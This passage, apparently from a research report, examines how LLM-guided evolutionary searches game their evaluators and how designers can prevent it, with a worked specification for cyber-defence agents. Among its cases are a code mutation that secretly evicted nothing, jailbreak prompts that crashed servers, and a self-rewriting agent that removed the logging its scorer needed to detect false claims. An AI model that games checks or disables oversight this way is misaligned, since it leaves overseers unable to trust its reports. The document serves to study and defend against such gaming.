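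A defender could use the same trick to get around a limit on isolating machines. If it returned a custom list whose reported length was always zero, the evaluator would count no isolated machines.

### Two failures in a search for memory-saving rules

Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, give a more detailed account of how an exploit got into a search. When a language model processes a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token (a piece of text) in a cache, and an eviction policy determines which results to discard to save memory. Poudel and colleagues evolved these policies and scored them by how well a model still performed on a set of long-text tasks.

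Two of four 500-iteration runs produced policies that scored 95.6 after supposedly discarding 88% of the cache. The model scored 95.7 with the whole cache. The scores were suspiciously close, so the researchers checked which tokens the policies kept and found that none had been discarded.

The language model had dropped a few characters from a line of code that sorted the tokens by importance and returned only the most important ones, so the line now returned the whole list. The evaluator didn't check how many tokens came back, and it ranked a policy that did nothing as the best in the run. After the researchers corrected the line, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0, compared with 84.6 for the best policy from elsewhere in the project. The evaluator now rejects any output of the wrong length.

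The same exploit appeared in a longer run. Comments in the starting program marked the part that the language model was allowed to edit, and the function that selected the tokens was outside it. At iteration 1,073 the best program was legitimate and scored 90.7 on the later of two test stages. By iteration 1,264 a program had dropped the same few characters from the protected function. It scored 95.6 and replaced the legitimate program as the best in the run.

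The markers had no effect because the standard instructions to the language model did not mention them, and the software that applied the model's edits did not check them.

Two runs out of four is an alarming rate, but both runs had the same gap in the evaluator, so the rate is weak evidence about searches in general. The mutation also required no ingenuity, since a random deletion could have made the same change and selection then favoured it.

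Many defence rules have the same form as this one. For example, a defender might rank machines by suspicion and isolate the top three. If a mutation removed the cut-off, the defender would isolate every machine on the network, and a score that counted only intrusions would reward it for doing so.

### The Gemini probes

The closest case to cyber defence is a detector that Google DeepMind developed for its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the detector, which is meant to identify requests for help with cyberattacks. It is a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers Gemini computes internally as it processes a request. A probe needs much less computation than checking each request with a second language model. The research informed probes that Google now uses in Gemini, though the detector judges text and does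 not defend a network.

The search began with an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each part of a request. When trained only on short requests, it missed about 88% of attacks hidden in very long ones. Training it on long requests as well largely solved the problem, but cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues therefore used AlphaEvolve to try about 2,500 designs, looking for one that could learn from short requests and still work on long ones.

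The score was the largest of several weighted error rates, measured on validation data that the probes had not trained on. The weight was 200 for false alarms on ordinary requests and 4 for missed attacks, so a 0.1% false alarm rate counted as much as missing 5% of attacks.

The researchers later retrained the starting probe and two evolved designs, one from early in the run and one from the end. They trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. The table gives test results in per cent.

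| Error | Starting probe | Early design | Final design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall weighted error | 3.53 | 2.87 | 2.53 |
| False alarms: ordinary short requests | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| False alarms: ordinary long requests | 0.0 | 1.11 | 1.72 |
| Missed attacks: long requests | 87.88 | 7.79 | 4.76 |
| Missed attacks: conversations | 35.91 | 33.20 | 32.05 |
| Missed attacks: known jailbreaks | 2.40 | 42.28 | 11.28 |
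| Missed attacks: rewritten as stories | 43.39 | 28.07 | 27.61 |

The overall error fell by one percentage point, or 28% of its starting value. This was less than the researchers had expected from the validation error during the search. They plot both errors over the run but do not state how far apart they were. They also write that the search closed about half the gap in test error between the starting probe and a perfect one. The 28% figure comes from later tests, which used different weights and retrained probes.

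Kramár and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to noise. The same design can do better or worse depending on its random starting point, and they believe a large early drop in validation error came from selecting lucky starts. The effect can be large in a search of this size. If 2,500 designs were equally good and their scores varied only by normally distributed luck, the best score would be about 3.5 standard deviations better than average. Averaging four training runs per design would halve that false gain. The researchers trained each design several times within the evaluator, which reduced the problem.

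The remaining improvement was probably real. When Kramár and colleagues resampled their results to simulate repeating the training and selection, the final evolved design beat the starting probe more than 96% of the time. But it did no better than a new probe the researchers had designed by hand, which beat it 51% of the time.

The gain also depends on the operators' priorities. The overall test error gives a missed attack a weight of 5 and a false alarm on an ordinary request a weight of 50. When Kramár and colleagues reduced the weight on missed attacks to 1, the starting probe had an error of 0.94% and the evolved probe 0.96%, so an operator who cared that little about missed attacks would have gained nothing from the search.

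The row for known jailbreaks shows a more serious problem. Jailbreaks are requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards, and the search score did not include them. The starting probe missed 2.4% of them, the early design 42.3% and the final design 11.3%. A team that looked only at the overall error would have seen it fall from 3.53 to 2.87 to 2.53. The evolved designs did miss fewer of the attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, which were also outside the score. The sizes of these changes are uncertain because each column shows a single trained probe, and results varied between training runs.

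The clear case of gaming in the project arose in a separate search, in which Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to improve the instructions for writing jailbreaks. In early runs, the score counted an attack as successful if the model gave no response, and AlphaEvolve sometimes produced extremely long jailbreaks that crashed the servers running the model. The tic-tac-toe exploit worked in essentially the same way, by crashing the opposing player.

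The researchers changed the score to count a missing response as a failure. They report that the improved instructions raised the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%. An attempt succeeded if the attack got past the detector and drew a harmful answer. They write that surprising failures of this sort were common.

A coevolving cyber gym could have the same fault. If an evolved attacker overloaded the defender's monitoring software and the evaluator read the silence as an undetected intrusion, attackers would evolve to cause crashes. Defenders would then spend their generations adapting to overload and not to realistic attacks. (Overload can be a real attack, so the designer would have to decide whether to count it.)

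### Do language models make gaming more likely?

Bäuerle and colleagues think exploits in AlphaEvolve can be especially ingenious because a language model writes the changes. This is plausible for the list with a false length, which takes several coordinated changes to the code. If an exploit needed three specific changes, and random mutation had a one in 100 chance of making each, it would make all three together once in a million attempts on average. A language model that knows how programmers define new kinds of list can write all three at once.

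But many exploits are much simpler. GenProg deleted its scorer's files without a language model, and the cache policies needed only one shortened line. For such exploits, a language model's knowledge of programming may make little difference.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, provide some indirect evidence. They simulated 32 real regulations without the corrections that had later closed their loopholes. A language model then wrote strategies for scoring highly under each set of rules, without being told to look for loopholes. The table compares three search methods given the same budget.

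| Method | Known loopholes found by the first strategy | Known loopholes found in total |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling many strategies independently | 33.75% | 53.75% |
| Evolution, with the model mutating and combining candidates | 43.44% | 53.44% |
| Reinforcement learning | 44.37% | 61.25% |

Evolution found loopholes sooner than independent sampling but ended with almost the same total. This suggests that most of the loopholes came from the language model's own proposals, and that selection mainly made some of them appear earlier. Another language model classified which strategies matched a known loophole, and its labels matched human judgements on 93 of 100 examples. The strategies were plans written in ordinary language, so the results may not apply to evolved programs.

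None of these studies compares the number of exploits that the same search produces with random mutation and with language-model mutation. The nearest comparison in cyber defence, an experiment by Hemberg and colleagues with older language models, did not measure gaming. In that experiment, language-model mutation mostly led to lower scores than random mutation.

Designers can tell a language model what the score is for, which may give it an advantage over random mutation. In the cache study, the model had no instruction to leave the protected code alone, so better instructions might have helped. But an agent can violate its instructions, as one did in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system in which coding agents evolve by rewriting their own code. Its developers scored agents on whether they falsely claimed to have used software tools, and the scorer relied on special markers in a log.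 One agent had been instructed not to change the markers, but it removed the code that logged them, so the scorer could no longer detect false claims. A defender that can rewrite its own code could stop recording its restores in the same way, even if it is instructed to leave the log alone.

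## Making the score harder to game

Instructions did not stop the agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine from interfering with its scorer, so designers need safeguards that work even when an agent ignores instructions. Most of the evidence on such safeguards comes from searches for ordinary programs, and very little from cyber defence.

### Review, property checks and isolation

The safeguard that takes the least effort is to look for loopholes in the evaluator before the run starts. According to Bäuerle and colleagues, the AI agent that does this for AlphaEvolve works from a list of exploits that the developers had already seen. Such an agent will mostly find exploits on its list, which fits the users' experience that others still appeared. Users can also test their evaluator in a sandbox and check scores and pictures of the results before they commit to days of computation. Bäuerle and colleagues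 acknowledge that they have little evidence of how well these tools work.

A cyber-defence team can also write bad defenders on purpose, such as one that does nothing, one that restores constantly like Agent A, one that blocks all traffic, and one that crashes the game at step 3. If any of them outscores a sensible hand-written defender, the score is wrong, and the team finds out after a few dozen games. This test catches only the loopholes that someone on the team thought of.

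The evaluator can also check every output for specified properties, as it now does for length in Poudel and colleagues' cache study. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes a program that was supposed to balance work across the specialised parts of an AI model, called experts. It got a high score by giving 97% of the experts zero weight. A check that every expert had some weight would have rejected the program.

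Rerunning a program does not replace such checks. One task in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) was to plan cheap data transfers across a cloud network. The evaluator calculated the bill from connection data that the program submitted, so a program could alter the data to reduce the bill to a fraction of the true cost. Repeated runs gave the same false bill, and only a comparison with the original network exposed it. In a cyber gym, the evaluator should likewise count compromised machines from the simulator's own records, never from a defender's report.

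Isolation prevents candidates from accessing the evaluator. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), a program written for the same cloud task searched the running code for functions with names such as "eval" and "sim", then tried to use them to test several plans and submit the best. A defender that could do this would preview the result of every action, which is impossible on a real network.

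The researchers responded by discarding all scores above 0.015, because genuine solutions reached only about 0.01. That rule would also discard a real breakthrough, and it would keep an exploit that scored 0.012. A safer design runs each candidate in a separate process that receives observations, returns actions and has no access to the evaluator's code or memory. This takes some engineering and slows each game a little. Separating the processes doesn't protect records that the defender can change through legal actions, so the gym should store its logs where a restore cannot wipe them.

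Limiting what a language model may edit also helps. *Let the Barbarians In* reports that gaming was more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite whole files than when it could make only limited edits. But with limited edits, the search can't find improvements that need changes elsewhere in the code.

### Changing the test conditions

Random test conditions stop a candidate from memorising the test, as the researchers found after always alternating food and poison. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) tested one form of this on language models. Each model saw descriptions of trains labelled eastbound or westbound and had to write a rule that explained the labels, such as that trains with a red car go east. Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name, and a checker that looked only at the labels accepted the list.

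Helff and colleagues then renamed the trains but left their properties unchanged. A proper rule still works on the renamed trains, while a list of names fails. The test detected no shortcuts by GPT-5-mini at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

They also trained two copies of a model by reinforcement learning. The copy trained with the ordinary checker increasingly passed that checker while failing the renaming test. For the copy trained with the renaming test, the gap between the two results stayed near zero. However, the renaming test was both that copy's training score and the measure of success. Both checkers would have accepted an answer that described each eastbound train by its full list of properties instead of its name.

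In a cyber gym, the designer can shuffle machine names and addresses and vary the layout, the start of the attack and the timing of users' work. Candidates can still exploit anything the designer forgets to vary. The variation also makes scores noisier, so each candidate needs to play more games. Giving every candidate in a generation the same random draws removes some of the noise.

### Removing suspected exploits

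An exploit that gets past these defences can spread quickly. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, the 69 best distinct programs from the worst run of a scheduling task all used the same exploit.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) presents Vesper, a system meant to stop programs from gaming the score. After the evaluator scores a program, a second AI agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs it flags cannot become parents.

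They tested Vesper on a geometry problem, fitting 26 circles into a square of side 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Two models wrote programs, with and without access to a database of earlier attempts. The reviewer was always the weaker model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Every run had the same budget of 40 million tokens. The table gives averages over two runs, except in the last column, which gives the best valid score from either run.

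| Model and database | Review | Programs tested | Flagged | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, no database | Off | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, no database | On | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, database | Off | 742 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, database | On | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, no database | Off | 110 | – | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, no database | On | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
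| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, database | Off | 90 | – | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, database | On | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 |

In the table from Ishibashi and colleagues, the stronger model's best score with review was the same in one comparison and lower in the other, although they write that review improved its results. They attribute the weaker model's lower scores to the overhead of review, but that model tested only 3 to 8% fewer programs. Each setting had only two runs, so the differences could be due to chance. They also don't report how many exploits the reviewer missed or how many legitimate programs it rejected.

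Review did keep false results out of the recorded scores. Without it, the stronger model's highest recorded score was over ten billion. The researchers later removed such results by discarding any score above 3. No valid score can be that high, because the circles' total area cannot exceed 1, so their radii cannot add up to more than √(26/π), or about 2.88.

The search still found excellent programs without review, perhaps because 30% of parents came from the lower-scoring 80% of the population. Many defence scores have no such limit that would reveal an exploit. A perfect score of 0 can come from an excellent defender, an exploit or a weak attacker, so review may be more useful for these scores than for circle packing.

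*Frontis-MA1* (2026) uses a similar reviewer in reinforcement learning. Some of its models had submitted randomly shuffled copies of a sample answer. A language model now reads each program before it runs, and any program it flags scores −0.5 without running. This saves computation but makes the reviewer's decision an explicit part of the score.

### Evaluators that evolve with the agents

A fixed evaluator may fall behind as candidates change. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluators evolve too. The system divides a search into periods. In each one, a single evaluator stays fixed and scores every candidate, while rival evaluators take a separate test on examples whose correct verdicts are known. A rival takes over at the end of the period only if it did better on that test. The system then deletes the scores that depended on the old evaluator,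 because scores from two evaluators are not on the same scale.

The known examples, which Iacob and colleagues call an anchor, keep the evaluators aligned with people's goals. An evaluator can't get promoted by giving the candidates high marks, because the candidates don't affect the anchor's verdicts. Evaluators are compared on a cautious estimate of accuracy, roughly the value that true accuracy has a 95% chance of exceeding, which reduces the effect of luck. An evaluator that was right 85 times in 100 gets about 0.78 and ranks above one that was right 9 times in 10, which gets about 0.64.

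Iacob and colleagues also prove a limit on how much accuracy can be lost through estimation errors. If every estimate of an evaluator's accuracy is within η of the truth, and the evaluator with the highest estimate is chosen, the new evaluator can be at most 2η less accurate than the old one. With errors of up to 3 percentage points, it could be up to 6 points less accurate.

The results are promising where independent tests exist. On a software-engineering benchmark, the best agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with fixed evaluators.

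The evidence is weaker in a search for programs that write scientific papers. Four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the resulting papers, compared with 21.8% from the fixed-evaluator search at a similar cost. One of the four reviewers came from the same search as the winning writer, but the gap remained among the other three, which accepted 42.0% on average compared with 25.7%. No human reviewed the papers, so it is unclear whether they were better.

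The paper search also used an "adversarial pool". When a new reviewer took over, the machine-written papers that the old one had accepted went into the pool as examples for later reviewers to reject. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search had accepted machine-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones, but the reviewer produced with the pool accepted both at similar rates. It was less accurate on the human papers, accepting only 32% of them when it should have accepted 50%.

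For cyber defence, the anchor could be a few hundred recorded games with analysts' verdicts on whether the defender behaved acceptably. Most of the effort would go into collecting the verdicts. An evaluator gets no reward for recognising an exploit that none of the recordings show. An adversarial pool could add examples, but a person should sort it first, because some of the defenders that an old evaluator accepted will be good ones.

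### Keeping the candidates varied

Selection can also preserve variety, so that one high scorer doesn't replace everything else. Lexicase selection, a method from genetic programming, compares candidates on one test at a time instead of adding the results together. To choose a parent, the program puts the tests in random order and keeps only the candidates that did best on the first. Among those, it keeps the best on the second, and so on until one remains. It reshuffles the tests for the next parent.

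Suppose a population contains copies of Agents A and B, and the tests consist of eight attacks and two measures of service to users. A does best on every attack and B does best on both measures of service, so whichever test comes first determines which agent is selected. Copies of A fill 80% of the next generation and copies of B fill 20%, regardless of how many of each there were before. If selection instead used tournaments scored only on compromised host-steps, copies of A would soon fill the whole population.

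But if an exploit does best on all ten tests, perhaps because it crashes the evaluator, lexicase selection gives it every place in the next generation. Under tournaments of two in a population of 100, it would need nine generations to take over. Lexicase selection therefore limits an exploit only when the exploit does poorly on at least one test. The method needs no extra games, but all candidates should face the same attacks, or one could win by drawing easier attacks on the first test.

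Quality-diversity search keeps good candidates of many kinds. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the best-known version, MAP-Elites. The designer chooses a few features of behaviour and divides their possible values into a grid. Each cell stores the highest-scoring candidate found with those values. The algorithm picks a stored candidate at random, changes it, tests the result and places it in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring candidate. *DEI* (2026), for example, evolves programs that fight over a simulated computer's memory, and one of its two features is the share of memory a program touches.

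If the number of restores were a feature, Agent A would occupy a cell for agents that restore often. It could never displace Agent B, which restores rarely, so the operators would see both at the end. An exploit unrelated to the features could still take over every cell. If each of its offspring landed in a random cell of a 100-cell grid, the exploit would spread from one cell to 99 in about 920 tests, roughly as fast as under tournaments of two in a population of 100. If nine in ten offspring landed in their parent's cell, the spread would take about ten times as long but would not stop.

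The evidence also suggests that variety alone is not enough to prevent gaming. AgentBreeder kept its designs varied and still produced the scaffold that refused users' requests. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes a MAP-Elites search that came to fool the model scoring it. A judge that compared candidates with each other was harder to fool.

MAP-Elites can also preserve lucky scores, since a stored candidate keeps its score until a higher-scoring one replaces it. In *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the archive's best hopping robot had a recorded score of about 2,648, but when the researchers watched it, it hopped a few steps and fell over. They measured the problem by rerunning each stored candidate ten times and comparing its average score with the recorded one.

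### Tests after the run

A held-out test uses attackers and networks that played no part in selection. Iacob and colleagues use three separate sets of tasks: one for guiding changes to the agents, one for selecting which agents and evaluators to keep, and one for scoring the selected agents after the search. *DEI* uses human-written opponents for its final measure, while the opponents used for its selection scores change during the run. In a cyber gym, a hand-written attacker such as Wrecker could serve as the held-out opponent, provided nobody had used it in training.

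The number of games limits what the test can show. If a defender gets through 300 held-out games without a serious failure, the operators can be about 95% confident that it would fail seriously in fewer than 1% of games of that kind. They still won't know how the defender would do against other kinds of attackers.

Choosing among several finalists by their held-out scores weakens the test, because the winner may just be lucky, as in the search for Gemini probes. The operators should pick one finalist before the held-out test or test the winner again on fresh games.

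Somebody should also look at what the defender does. Hicks and colleagues advise recording which actions it takes and where, in addition to the breakdown of attacks described earlier. A picture of a game may be more useful than the program's code, since Bäuerle and colleagues found that mathematicians mostly judged programs of 1,000 lines or more by pictures and constructed examples. *EvilGenie* (2025) compares several ways to catch gaming in programming tasks, including held-out tests, model judges and detection of edits to test files. It finds that the best choice depends on whether the user wants to prevent errors or find every case.

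If an inspection finds an exploit, the team needs an earlier program to return to. Poudel and colleagues went back to the legitimate program from their long run, although the search had not kept it. Saving the best candidate at regular intervals adds almost no overhead.

The last test is the real network, where the defender can start with few permissions. At first it might only suggest actions, so staff can see how many they would approve. It could then be allowed to isolate laptops for ten minutes at a time, and later to restore them. A separate access-control system should enforce these limits, because the agent may have evolved ways around limits written into it.

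A trial of this kind quickly shows whether the defender disrupts users, but it provides much less evidence of how well the defender protects the company. If a company faces one serious intrusion a year on average, a three-month trial has only about a 22% chance of including one. Staff would also need to stage attacks to test protection.

### When a check becomes part of the score

The main objection to all these safeguards is that any check used to choose parents becomes part of the score, and selection will favour candidates that get around it. If a reviewer misses one exploit in 20, about five will get through in a run that produces 100, and one is enough to take over a population. The offspring of a candidate that gets through are also likely to inherit whatever made the reviewer miss its exploit.

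Some of the shortcuts in Helff and colleagues' study were already hard to spot. GPT-5 wrote one that looked like a general rule but was a list of particular train cars. Helff and colleagues think training may have encouraged such disguises but did not test this directly.

A check used only for final acceptance exerts much less selection pressure, unless people try again after each failure. If the same reviewer sees one finalist and it is an exploit, the chance of missing it is 5%. If people submit ten exploits in turn, and the chances of detection are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 40%, rising to 92% with 50 exploits.

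Leaving every check to the end is also risky, because an exploit may have filled the population by then and wasted the run. It seems best to run checks throughout that take little compute and test definite properties, such as whether the game reached its last step, because these are harder to get around than a reviewer's opinion. The final check should use different attackers and people so that it doesn't have the same blind spots as the earlier ones.

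### A worked specification

Hicks and colleagues advise designers to write down the network, the business needs, the valuable assets, the expected attackers and the defender's powers before they build anything. The following invented specification is for three agents that defend a company with 24 laptops and six servers. Each game has 100 steps and 1,000 user requests.

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
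| Goal | Staff can work, customer files stay private, and two administrators can keep up with repairs |
| Measure | Working minutes lost: 1 per failed request, 5 per step that red holds a laptop, 60 per step that red holds a server, 20 per restore, and 5,000 per stolen customer file |
| Constraints | No more than 5% of requests fail; the agents have no action that isolates the payroll server or deletes logs or backups |
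| Opponents | No attacker in half the games; evolving attackers and stored past attackers in the rest |
| Held-out tests | 300 games against attackers written by outsiders, and 300 without an attack, all on new network layouts |
| Stopping rule | 100 generations, or 20 without improvement against a fixed set of stored attackers |

Each candidate is a single program with separate rules for each position. Copies of it run at the gateway, among the laptops and among the servers, and evolution selects candidates by the result their copies achieve as a team.

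Measuring losses in minutes gives the service manager and the security analyst a common unit, though the weights remain judgements. Suppose Agent A makes 100 restores and fails 400 requests, which loses 2,400 minutes. Agent B, with five restores, 20 failed requests and 30 steps in which red holds a laptop, loses 270. If red held a server instead, B would lose 1,920, still less than A. The team should repeat this comparison with its other deliberately bad defenders, and again with each weight halved and doubled. The evaluator counts a machine as held if red controls it at any point in a step, as in the ground-truth score.

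Teams that exceed the 5% limit rank below all others, in order of how far they exceed it. A game that crashes gets the worst possible score.

A search with 50 candidates, each playing 20 games per generation, takes 100,000 games over 100 generations, or about 28 hours on one processor if a game takes a second. The designers should run the search at least five times from different random starting points. Names, layouts and attack times change every generation but are the same for all candidates in the same generation.

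The run pauses if a property check fails, or if the best score improves more in one generation than in the previous ten combined. A person then reads the game logs. If the logs contain an exploit, the team repairs the evaluator and restarts from a candidate saved before the exploit appeared.

The team chooses one finalist before it opens the held-out acceptance tests. The finalist passes if no customer file is stolen, no more than 5% of requests fail, and it loses fewer minutes than the company's current defence. If it fails, the team can try one more finalist on a second sealed set of tests. If that one also fails, the team revises the specification and asks outsiders to write new tests before it runs the search again.
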